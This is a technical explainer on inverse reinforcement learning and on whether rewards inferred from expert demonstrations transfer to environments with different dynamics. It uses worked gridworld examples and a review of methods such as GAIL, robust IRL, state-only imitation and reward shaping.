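# Whether Rewards Learned from Demonstrations Transfer to Environments with Different Dynamics

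## Learning a reward from demonstrations and reusing it elsewhere

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what an expert, such as a driver, a pilot or another program, is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The output is a reward function, which gives each situation a number, high where the expert seems to want to be. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on a numerical reward, can then train a new agent on the inferred reward. The new agent may operate in a different environment from the expert's. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a different car in another. The answer depends on how much the demonstrations reveal about the reward and on what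 differs between the two settings.

### A world of six cells

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, and a grid of three rows and two columns is enough to define its parts. The left-hand cells are L1, L2 and L3 from top to bottom, and the right-hand cells are R1, R2 and R3. A thin wall separates the columns, except for one gap between L1 and R1. An agent starts in L2 and wants to reach R2, directly across the wall.

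Each cell is a state. In each state the agent picks one of five actions: up, down, left, right or stay. The dynamics, or transition law, written P(s′|s,a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. Choosing "right" in L1 takes the agent to R1 with probability 1, but a wall blocks "right" in L2, so the agent stays in L2. On a slippery floor, the same action could lead to any of several cells. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

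Let the reward be 1 for every step the agent spends in R2 and 0 elsewhere. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, the best policy goes up, right and down and then stays put, for a return of 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. A policy that wastes two moves before following the same path gets 5.90. Its regret, the best achievable return minus the return it gets, is 1.39. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to score learners by regret instead of by the number of states in which they differ from the expert, because a mistake in one state can ruin the whole task but barely change that number.

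Occupancy is how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted in the same way. The best policy has occupancy 1 on (L2, up), 0.9 on (L1, right), 0.81 on (R1, down) and 7.29 on (R2, stay). Multiplying each figure by the reward there and adding up gives the return, and this works for any policy and any reward. (Some authors, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour among them, multiply occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to one.)

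Occupancy depends on the dynamics as well as the policy. Suppose we close the top gap and open one at the bottom, between L3 and R3. The old policy now goes up to L1 and pushes against the wall forever. Its occupancy on (L1, right) rises from 0.9 to 9, its return falls to 0, and its regret is 7.29. The first maze is the source environment, where the expert gave the demonstrations, and the second is the target environment, where the learner must act.

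### Copying the expert, or explaining the expert

Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to the expert's actions, treating each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as the correct output. It uses no reward. Demonstrations from the best policy in the source maze contain "up" in L2, "right" in L1, "down" in R1 and "stay" in R2, but nothing for L3 or R3, so a clone's actions in those two states depend arbitrarily on the fitting procedure. Cloning can perform poorly even in an unchanged environment. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that small errors carry the learner into states the expert seldom visited, where it makes further errors, so cloning tends to need a lot of data.

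IRL looks for a reward that would account for the actions. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) began with an expert who acts optimally. Suppose the expert takes action a₁ in every state and the reward depends only on the state. Then, in the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reproduces, a reward vector R explains the expert exactly when

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

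P_a is the table of transition probabilities under action a, and (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R lists the return from each state if the agent follows the expert. The inequality therefore requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Both the next-state probabilities and the returns depend on the source dynamics. Many rewards satisfy the condition, including a reward of zero everywhere.

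Since real experts are seldom exactly optimal, most current methods assume a soft-optimal expert, who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus for keeping choices random. Such an expert takes worse actions less often but never with probability zero. Thep​robability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where λ sets the size of the bonus and Q(s,a) is the return, including future bonuses, from taking a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the method built on this assumption the most popular formulation of IRL. Economists had separately developed nearly the same model. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that it matches the logit models econometricians use to infer preferences from choices.

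Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, add a third common model, in which the expert's choices follow the same exponential rule but Q is the ordinary optimal return, with no bonus for future randomness. In the six cells, going up from L2 is worth 7.29 and waiting one step first is worth 6.56. With a temperature of 1 (temperature replaces λ in this model), such an expert goes up about twice as often as it waits. With a temperature of 0.1, it goes up about 1,500 times as often. An IRL algorithm inverts the assumed model, so the same record of behaviour yields different rewards under different assumptions about the expert.

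The classic algorithm for the soft-optimal expert represents the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as distance to the goal or contact with a wall, and proceeds as follows.

1. Guess the weights and compute the soft-optimal policy they imply, working backwards from future values.
2. Run that policy forward and work out how much of each feature it accumulates.
3. Raise the weights of features the expert accumulated more of than the policy did, lower the others, and repeat until the totals agree.

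In this form the algorithm needs known dynamics and few enough states to enumerate. Later versions use neural networks and sampled experience, and some are very large. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function for Google Maps that has 360 million parameters, was fitted to 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy without learning a separate reward. The learner runs its current policy, and a classifier trains on state-action pairs from both the learner and the expert. The classifier outputs D(s,a), its estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner. The learner treats log D as a cost, updates its policy slightly towards pairs that look like the expert's, and repeats the process. For a given policy, the best possible classifier outputs the learner's occupancy divided by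 the sum of the learner's and the expert's. When the two occupancies match, this ratio is one half for every pair the agents visit, so the training signal is flat. The classifier's output therefore compares the current learner with the expert in one environment, which is less informative than a description of the task.

GAIL imitates experts well, but Ho and Ermon tested it only where the learner and expert shared the same dynamics. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Ho and Ermon also proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning, with no restriction on the form of the reward, produces a policy whose occupancy equals the expert's. If the only aim is to match the expert, inferring a reward first is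 indirect, and they questioned the need for it.

### The claim that the reward is what transfers

Ng and Russell had already given the reason that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...", in the wording The Gradient quotes. Later authors often repeat the sentence without "robust". Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) list it as a "presupposition", which seems right because the paper's own results are about other questions. The paper characterises the rewards under which a given policy is optimal and derives three algorithms for choosing among them. Rawat and Rust quote a milder remark from the same paper, that the reward "often" gives a more parsimonious description of behaviour. But a parsimonious description can still be wrong in a new environment.

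Arora and Doshi, who credit the argument to Russell, point out that even a slight change in transition noise can make a policy unusable while leaving the reward unchanged. In the six-cell example, moving the gap makes "up in L2" the wrong move, but "1 in R2, 0 elsewhere" still correctly describes what the expert wants. However, this argument concerns the expert's true reward, and an IRL algorithm returns a reward that explains the expert's behaviour under the source dynamics, which may differ from the true one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write that IRL "is believed to" describe the task in a more transferable way than cloning does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) is less cautious and presents IRL as the "more generalizable alternative" to copying actions.

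### Three ways to carry learning across

Experiments on this claim follow three protocols, which differ in what the learner takes into the target environment.

| Protocol | What crosses over | Training in the source | Training in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy transfer | The finished policy | All of it | None |
| Reward transfer | The finished reward, now fixed | Inference of the reward | A new policy, trained on that reward |
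| Imitation in the target | The expert's recorded demonstrations | None | The whole imitation algorithm, including its reward or classifier |

Reward transfer, imitation in the target environment, and policy transfer can all be called "zero-shot" in the sense that none uses demonstrations from the target environment. But the first two let the agent train fully in that environment, while policy transfer allows no training there. A zero-shot score therefore means little unless the reader knows which protocol produced it.

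The protocol is a separate choice from the algorithm. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) tests IRL algorithms on a simulated four-legged robot under two of the protocols, "data transfer" (imitation in the target) and "reward transfer". Other comparisons change the algorithm and the protocol together. In *OPIRL* (2021), IRL methods retrain on their learned reward in the target environment, while imitation methods, which learn no reward, run their old policy unchanged. The imitation methods failed to move forward, but some of the gap may exist because only the IRL methods trained in the target environment.

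In their survey, Rawat and Rust argue that GAIL's training signal "bakes in" the source dynamics, and they cite as a dramatic demonstration a GAIL-trained robot ant that fails once two of its legs stop working. Their argument about the signal is sound, since occupancies depend on dynamics. But the experiment, which comes from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), is labeled "GAIL, policy transfer" in the results. The ant ran its old policy on its new body without being retrained on GAIL's signal, so the result is evidence about reusing a policy and doesn't test whether the signal can be reused.

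### What can change between source and target

In the simplest case, which most theorems cover, the states and actions stay the same and only the dynamics change, as when the floor of the same six cells becomes slippery. Lazzati and Metelli also allow a different starting state, a different discount factor, and a spending limit that the expert never faced.

Changing the agent's body is a variant of this. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) separates changes to the agent from changes to its surroundings. In the ant experiment, two legs shrink and their joints become about 150 times harder to move. The goal is still to run forward and the number of actions is the same, but the old gait no longer works. In the maze experiment, the agent's body stays the same and the layout changes, so the way around the wall is on the right instead of the left.

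Features that never appeared in the source environment are a harder problem. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues consider a robot that encounters a new type of terrain, such as lava. A designer wrote the robot's reward by hand, but a reward inferred from demonstrations has the same problem. If no demonstration contained lava, and nothing else links lava to what the expert wanted, no amount of data from the source environment will determine the reward for crossing it.

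New layouts fall between these cases because a moved wall can be described in two ways. If a state is just a cell, there are six states, and the position of the gap is part of the dynamics. Moving the gap from top to bottom then changes the outcome of four of the thirty state-action pairs ("right" in L1 and L3, and "left" in R1 and R3). If a state is a cell together with the position of the gap, there are twelve states, and both mazes have the same dynamics. The source and target then differ only in their starting states, which are (L2, gap at top) and (L2, gap at bottom). The second description better fits an agent that sees the maze as an image.

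Both descriptions are correct, but a theorem stated for the first may not apply to the second. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees for new dynamics assume that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. Starting episodes in randomly chosen cells can ensure this under the first description but not under the second, which has twelve states, because an agent that starts with the gap at the top never reaches the six states in which the gap is at the bottom. Meeting the assumption would require starting some of the expert's episodes with the gap at the bottom, which means collecting demonstrations in the target environment.

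In the second description, the source and target have the same dynamics, but a learned reward can still fail to transfer. In Lazzati and Metelli's formulation, demonstrations constrain the reward through the expert's choices in the states the expert reaches. The expert never reaches the six states with the gap at the bottom, and nothing that happens in them affects returns in the source maze. A reward that pays 1 in R2 when the gap is at the top, and 1 in L3 when it is at the bottom, therefore explains the demonstrations perfectly. An agent trained on it in the target maze would step down into L3 and stay there. Ruling this out requires assuming that the reward for being in a cell is the same wherever the gap is. The six-state description already includes this assumption, because a reward defined on cells alone cannot depend on the gap.

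## Copying behaviour when the environment has changed

Learning a reward is worthwhile only if training on it works better in the target environment than copying the expert. When the gap in the six-cell maze moves to the bottom, an agent trained on the true reward goes down, right and up to R2 and earns 7.29, while one that copies the source demonstrations earns nothing. More demonstrations from the source maze wouldn't help, because they would repeat the old route and never cover L3 or R3. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that if the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited source demonstrations don't determine its actions in the target.

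Smaller changes can also make a copied policy fail. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, trained a simulated ant to walk under normal gravity and found that its policy transferred poorly to half gravity. Chae, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics*, trained robots with a version of GAIL at a single strength of gravity. The one-legged hopper performed well only very close to that strength, while the four-legged ant was less sensitive. Both experiments tested policy transfer, so they don't show whether copying would work if the learner could practise in the target environment.

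### Imitating along a blocked route

If the learner is allowed to practise in the target environment, it can run the whole imitation algorithm there. But GAIL requires the learner to match the expert's occupancy, and no policy can do that in the altered maze, because the expert reached R1 and R2 without entering L3 and every route to the right-hand column now passes through L3.

What the learner does instead depends on the recordings. Suppose each recording, and each of the learner's own attempts, ends on arrival in R2. The expert's occupancy is then 1 on (L2, up), 0.9 on (L1, right) and 0.81 on (R1, down). A GAIL learner earns −log D per step, where D is the learner's share of the combined occupancy. If it walks up and keeps pushing against the wall where the gap used to be, it earns 0.69 for the step up and 0.095 for each push, a discounted total of 1.55. This is more than it would earn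 by taking the detour through L3. Once it has tried the detour, it gets no reward there, because the expert never took any of those three steps and D is therefore 1 for each.

If the recordings continue after arrival, the comparison reverses, and taking the detour matches the expert better than pushing against the wall. Of the expert's total occupancy of 10, 7.29 is on (R2, stay). A policy that takes the detour and waits in R2 reproduces all 7.29, while pushing against the wall reproduces only 1.9. A blocked route misleads the learner most when most of the recording is travel along that route.

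Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, give a general reason why exactly matching the expert's state-action occupancy fails. This occupancy determines the policy, since π(a|s) is the occupancy of (s, a) divided by the total for s. A learner that matched it would therefore have to follow the expert's policy, but under different dynamics that policy visits states with different frequencies, unless the change affects only actions the expert never takes. Matching only how often the expert visits each state may still be possible, because different actions can lead to the same states.

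### What a mismatch can cost

In Viano and colleagues' setting, the expert acts optimally in the source environment. The learner trains only in the target environment and is given the expert's state visitation frequencies but not the source dynamics. It runs the IRL algorithm for a soft-optimal expert, with a reward that depends only on the state, to find a policy whose state occupancy equals the expert's. Although the algorithm produces a reward, the learner uses it to imitate the expert in the target.

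They measure the distance d between the two transition laws by adding up, for each state-action pair, the absolute differences between the next-state probabilities, and then taking the largest total over all pairs. It runs from 0 to 2. If the learner can match the expert's state occupancy, then

lost return ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward, and the loss is relative to a learner whose expert had acted in the target. The proof is short. When reward depends only on the state, a learner that visits states as often as the expert did earns exactly what the expert earned in the source. Its loss is the difference between the best returns achievable in the two environments, and a known result bounds that difference in terms of d. For a soft-optimal expert, the bound gains a further term proportional to √d/(1 − γ)³.

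A three-state example from the same paper illustrates the size of the loss. From the start, action 1 leads to a good state with probability 1 − ε and to a bad one with probability ε, while action 2 always leads to the bad state. The agent then stays in that state forever, earning 1 per step in the good state and −1 in the bad one. Let ε be 0.1 in the source and 0 in the target, so that d = 0.2, and let γ = 0.99. The expert always takes action 1 and ends up in the bad state a tenth of the time. In the target, action 1 always leads to the good state, so to match the expert the learner must deliberately take action 2 a tenth of the time. Its expected discounted return is 79.2 instead of the possible 99, a loss of 19.8.

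For the same case the bound is 1,980, which is ten times the largest loss any policy could have here. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but the loss in their example is γd/(1 − γ), smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The example shows that losses can grow in proportion to d, but not that they grow with the square of the effective time horizon. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is useful only when d is below about 0.02.

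Moving the gap in the six-cell maze displaces only one wall, but it gives d = 2, the maximum, because "right" in L1 always led to R1 before and now never does. The bound would be 180, although no policy in this maze can earn more than 10. It also doesn't strictly apply, because matching is impossible.

The paper also tests whether matching is possible by writing the requirement as linear equations in the learner's action probabilities. It states that a matching policy exists exactly when the equations have a solution, but a solution can include negative numbers, which no policy can have as probabilities. For example, if the two environments are swapped so that only the learner slips, the learner would have to take action 1 with probability 1.11 and action 2 with probability −0.11 to reach the good state as often as the expert. The test can therefore rule out matching but can't guarantee it.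 In this case the learner's failure to match is harmless, because it gets closest to the expert by always taking action 1, which is also the best policy.

For reward transfer, Viano and colleagues prove a looser bound, which includes the extra √d term even when the expert is optimal. Both bounds are so loose that comparing them is little help in judging which protocol works better in practice.

### Training against an opponent

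In the example, the learner copies the expert's slips as if the expert had intended them. To remedy this, Viano and colleagues propose producing the slips some other way during training. At each step, the learner's policy chooses the action with probability α, and an opponent chooses it with probability 1 − α.

1. Run this mixture of policies in the target and compute its state occupancy.
2. Raise the reward of states the expert visited more often than the mixture did, and lower the reward of the others.
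3. Recompute both policies for the new reward, the learner's to be soft-optimal and the opponent's to make the learner's return as low as possible.
4. Repeat until the occupancies agree, then discard the opponent and keep the learner's policy.

With α = 0.9 in the three-state example, the opponent picks the bad state a tenth of the time. The learner can then match the expert by always taking action 1, and it loses nothing when the opponent is removed. With α = 0.95, the opponent causes only half the slips, and the learner still loses 10.4.

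The best setting here is 1 − α = d/2, so the method needs a rough estimate of how far the source dynamics are from the target's, and the two need to be fairly close. For the moved gap, d/2 is 1, so the opponent would choose every action. The general theory doesn't show that the method helps, so the case for it rests on the example and the experiments. When matching is possible, the method's guarantee is weaker than the standard algorithm's, because the bound gains a term of 2(1 − α)R_max/(1 − γ)².

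Those experiments used four gridworlds, plus a fifth grid in which coloured objects determined the reward. Moves were deterministic, except for a small probability of landing in a random cell. This probability ranged from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner, which kept d below about 0.4. As the expert's noise rose above the learner's, the standard algorithm's return fell steadily, while the robust version's return stayed close to that of an agent given the true reward.

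The robust version began to fail at noise levels that fit the theory well. With learner noise of 0.05, its return started to fall once the expert's noise passed 0.10 for α = 0.95 and 0.15 for α = 0.9. An opponent stronger than necessary reduced the return somewhat. When the expert's environment was the less noisy one, the standard algorithm generally did well, as the swapped example suggests. However, the main plots show whichever α performed best, which a learner could not identify without the true reward.

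### Matching states and ignoring actions

When the same action has different effects in the two environments, the expert's actions are a poor guide, and the states it visits may be a better one. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods based on this idea, known as state-only imitation. The learner may still be unable to follow the expert step by step, as when a slow robot imitates a fast one. Burnwal and colleagues report that methods for learners with different dynamics therefore match how often each state occurs, without requiring the learner to reproduce the expert's sequence.

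Matching successive pairs of states is more demanding. In the altered maze, no action leads from L1 to R1, so the learner can never reproduce that step. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) addresses this problem by training an intermediary policy in the learner's environment and using it as a substitute expert.

Gangwani and Peng use a similar substitute. Their learner keeps a buffer of the five best trajectories it has produced. A separate network, the critic, scores each trajectory by how closely its states resemble the expert's, and better trajectories replace worse ones. Meanwhile, the learner imitates the buffer, including the actions, with an adversarial IRL algorithm. Because the learner produced these trajectories in the target environment, every step is possible and the actions work there.

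The experiments compared this method with a version of GAIL that uses only states. Each learned from a single expert recording of 1,000 states, and the returns are averages over eight runs. Doubling the body density of a two-legged runner cut GAIL's return from 5,974 to 923 and this method's from 5,240 to 3,975. Tripling a hopper's joint friction cut GAIL's return from 2,130 to 810 and this method's from 2,751 to 2,084. The method did less well with the ant at half gravity, where its return fell from 3,320 to 1,617. Some of these losses may be unavoidable, since a heavier or stiffer robot may not be able to achieve as high a return.

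The method sets no explicit limit on the size of the change, but the learner has to come across trajectories that resemble the expert's, and the method needs a sensible measure of resemblance. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that critics of this type usually rely on straight-line distance between states, which can favour a state that is near the expert's but from which the agent cannot reach it. For example, L2 and R2 are side by side, but the agent needs three moves to get from one to the other. Yang and colleagues replace straight-line distance with one learned from a small sample of random movement, which reflects how states connect. They designed this for imitation in a single environment. To help with a moved wall, the random sample would have to come from the target environment.

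### One policy for a range of dynamics

Chae and colleagues prepare the learner for the change. Their method, RIME, assumes that the dynamics vary along known parameters, such as gravity or the robot's mass, and that an expert has given demonstrations at a few settings. The learner practises at all of those settings to produce a single policy, which runs at new settings without further training.

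Training uses one classifier for each combination of a setting where the learner practises and an expert it might imitate, so N settings need N² classifiers. A less demanding version shares most of the weights between them. At each step the learner receives the signal from the expert it currently resembles least, which keeps it from copying one expert well and ignoring the others. Practising in all the settings also matters. When Chae and colleagues used demonstrations from several settings but let the learner practise in only one, the results were better than ordinary GAIL's but still unsatisfactory.

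One argument for comparing policies directly, instead of occupancies, is that occupancies averaged over N environments no longer determine the policy. It relies on there being N times as many unknowns as equations, but each environment supplies its own full set of equations. Dividing the averaged occupancy of each state-action pair by the total for its state still recovers the policy. The real obstacle is that experts adapted to different dynamics may act differently in the same state, in which case no single policy can match them all.

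With experts at 50 and 150 per cent of normal gravity, the hopper averaged 2,887 across the whole range and never fell below 2,332. A GAIL variant trained on the same pooled demonstrations averaged 1,798, with a low of 959. RIME also held up when gravity and mass varied together, with experts only at the four extreme combinations, and Chae and colleagues conjecture that extremes will be enough with more parameters. The number of extreme combinations doubles with each parameter, though, so the demonstrations would become expensive. (A later section compares RIME with methods that learn a reward from several environments.)

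These scores are for settings between the sampled extremes, and the method depends on intermediate settings requiring similar behaviour. That assumption fails when the gap moves, because the expert in one maze goes up from L2 and the expert in the other goes down. A policy whose only input is the current cell cannot match both.

### Stopping when the demonstrations give no guidance

Goel and colleagues accept that copying will sometimes fail, so they let the learner stop. The learner receives recordings of an expert in the source environment, which include actions, and recordings of the same expert in the target environment, which show only states, such as dashcam footage from a new city. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, has three steps when policies are deterministic.

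1. From a fixed class of policies, keep every one that agrees with all the source demonstrations, and choose one to run.
2. Use the target recordings to select a small set of validators from the surviving policies. Whenever a survivor would depart from the chosen policy somewhere along a target recording, some validator should usually depart from it at least as early.
3. Run the chosen policy, and stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

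If the expert's policy belongs to the class, it is one of the survivors, so the learner will usually stop before it departs from the expert. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or the size of the class.

The guarantee covers two quantities: the probability of stopping in the source, and the regret in the target up to the moment of stopping, as a fraction of the largest possible cost of an episode. With n recordings of each kind, both are at most

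6 √(6k log|Π| / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and k is log₂(5/δ) rounded up. The size of the change in dynamics doesn't appear. The constants are large, however. For 1,000 policies and 95 per cent confidence, bringing both quantities below 10 per cent takes about a million recordings of each kind. For policies that choose actions at random, the guarantee improves more slowly with the number of source recordings.

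The drawback of this generality is that the learner may stop often. The number of stops in the target is limited only if the expert's state sequences there resemble those in the source, and after a large change the learner may stop in nearly every episode. The theorem also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. If a state in the maze is just a cell, this is false, because a competent expert goes up from L2 before the gap moves and down afterwards. Every surviving policy still goes up from L2 and right from L1, so the validators all agree and the learner pushes against the wall without stopping. If the state includes the position of the gap, one policy can cover both mazes. L2 with the gap at the bottom is then an unfamiliar state where surviving policies can disagree, so the learner can stop before its first move. Goel and colleagues extend the theory to experts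 that differ between environments, with a guarantee that weakens as the difference grows.

The experiments used an approximate version of the algorithm in five simulated tasks, with 30 source demonstrations per task. When the learner stopped, the expert took over. The score is the fraction of the gap between the clone's return and the expert's return that the learner and expert closed together.

| Task and change | Share of the gap closed | Source episodes with a stop |
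|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40 per cent heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker, motor torque cut to 40 per cent | 51% | 1.6% |

These figures measure how well the learner times its request for help, since the expert does the work after the handover. Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only in the pendulum task. In the other four, a random selection from the same pool of policies did about as well. In the walker task, handing over closed only 11 to 14 per cent of the gap with torque at 60 per cent or with wind. After a single shove at the start of an episode, it closed none of the gap, because the states that followed looked like those in the source environment and so the validators did not disagree.

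## Why a reward that explains the demonstrations can fail under new dynamics

Training on the true reward would avoid the problems with copying, but an IRL algorithm can at most narrow the possibilities to the feasible set. This set contains every reward function under which the expert would choose the demonstrated behaviour. These functions all explain the demonstrations equally well, but in a target environment some lead an agent to the best policy and others to the worst.

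In a world with three states, we can write out the whole set of rewards that explain the demonstrations. From the start state S, "left" leads to a goal G and "right" leads to a dead end D. After that move, the agent has no more choices and stays where it is forever. The true reward is 1 for every step in G and 0 otherwise. The value of a state is the best return available from it. With γ = 0.9, the values are V(G) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, V(D) = 0 and V(S) = 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the expert goes left.

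Only two properties of a candidate reward affect the choice at S. Let u be how much more reward it gives for choosing left than right, and let w be how much more valuable G is than D, measured from S. An extra 1 per step in G adds 9 to w. An agent trained on the candidate prefers left by u + w. The true reward has u = 0 and w = 9.

If the expert is optimal, an observer who sees it go left learns only that u + w is at least 0. If the expert is soft-optimal with λ = 1, the ratio of its choices depends on the size of its preference. It goes left about 8,100 (e⁹) times as often as it goes right, so with enough demonstrations the observer can work out that u + w = 9. But no number of demonstrations from this world will show how the 9 divides between u and w.

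### Potential shaping

One way to get from the true reward to other members of the feasible set is potential shaping. Choose a function Φ, the potential, that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a next state s′. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The proof takes a few lines. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions sum to

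[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The terms cancel in pairs, except for −Φ(s₀) and a final term that discounting shrinks to zero. All policies that start in s₀ therefore lose the same amount, Φ(s₀), and their ranking doesn't change. Shaping doesn't alter the entropy bonus, so the soft-optimal policy also stays the same. Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

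The proof does not depend on the transition law, so shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches. However, many IRL methods learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. The shaping term in such a reward uses the state that the action leads to in the source environment, so its value stays the same even when new dynamics make the action lead to a different state.

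In the three-state world, let Φ be the value function V.

| Move in the source | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from S, to G | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Right from S, to D | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 | −9 |
| Staying in G | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| Staying in D | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |

The shaped reward gives nothing for being in G and only imposes a penalty of 9 for going right, so u = 9 and w = 0. In the source, an agent trained on this reward behaves just like the expert. If the exits are swapped, so that left leads to D and right leads to G, the penalty still applies to going right. The agent therefore goes left and gets a true return of 0 when it could have gotten 9. In the swapped world, an agent prefers left by u − w, so any candidate with u above 4.5 leads it to the dead end.

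IRL algorithms can return rewards like this one. *Learning Robust Rewards* shows that the basic form of its algorithm, adversarial IRL, converges to a reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. For the expert in the three-state world, this reward is −0.0001 for left and −9.0001 for right, almost exactly the shaped reward in the table.

Training on a reward that explains the demonstrations can amount to copying the expert. Let the reward be λ log π(a|s), where π is the expert's policy, and suppose that every next state has a value of zero. A soft-optimal agent with temperature λ then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(log π(a|s)) = π(a|s). The value of its current state is λ log Σ π(a|s) = λ log 1 = 0, which agrees with the supposition. This calculation doesn't depend on the transition dynamics, so in any environment with the same states and actions,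 the soft-optimal policy for this reward is the expert's old policy. Transferring the reward therefore gives the same result as transferring the policy. In several experiments in *Learning Robust Rewards*, a reward of this kind simply encouraged the agent to mimic the expert, and the agent failed once the environment changed.

### Moving reward between possible next states

If the reward also depended on the next state, the shaping term could adjust to new dynamics, but this creates another ambiguity. Suppose an action leads to state x or state y with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for reaching either state, and another gives 2 for x and 0 for y. Both give 1 on average, so the expert behaves the same way under both. If the action always leads to y in the target environment, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

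In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. It covers any change to the rewards that keeps the average reward for each action the same. Rewards for moves that never happen in the source environment don't affect any average, so redistribution can change them arbitrarily. In the three-state world, going left never leads to D until the exits swap. A candidate reward function could therefore assign 50 to going left and reaching D and still fit the demonstrations perfectly.

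*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which redistributing reward reverses an agent's preferences. The source environment is a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other three directions work similarly. In the target environment, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses. The following rewards produce the reversal the paper describes.

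| Where the agent lands | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 3 | −3 |
| Up-right or down-right | 0 | 3 |
| Directly left | −3 | 3 |
| Up-left or down-left | 0 | −3 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, both rewards give an average of 1 for choosing right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down, so no demonstration could distinguish them. On the dry grid, reward A gives 3 for going right and reward B gives −3.

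Going back to rewards that depend only on the state and action removes this ambiguity, but it can make the reward wrong when the dynamics change. Under any one transition law, replacing the rewards for different next states with their average changes nothing. Skalse and Abate point out, though, that the two versions are equivalent only under that law. If the expert wants to reach a certain cell, a reward that assigns the average to an action is wrong once that action leads elsewhere.

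### What one soft-optimal expert reveals

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for a soft-optimal expert whose reward depends on the state and action. Such an expert's policy satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where both Q and V include future entropy bonuses. Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state, so rearranging gives

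r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′. Demonstrations supply π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that V could be anything: for any assignment of a number v(s) to each state, exactly one reward has v as its value function and π as its soft-optimal policy. The terms containing v are a shaping term with Φ = −v, averaged over next states in the source. Setting v to zero everywhere gives the log-probability reward that only teaches copying.

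Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. In the six-cell maze, a reward consists of 30 numbers, one for each state-action pair. The expert's policy supplies only four independent numbers per cell, 24 in all, because the five action probabilities in each cell must sum to one. That leaves six numbers undetermined, one for each state. One of the six corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, which does not affect transfer, but the other five can.

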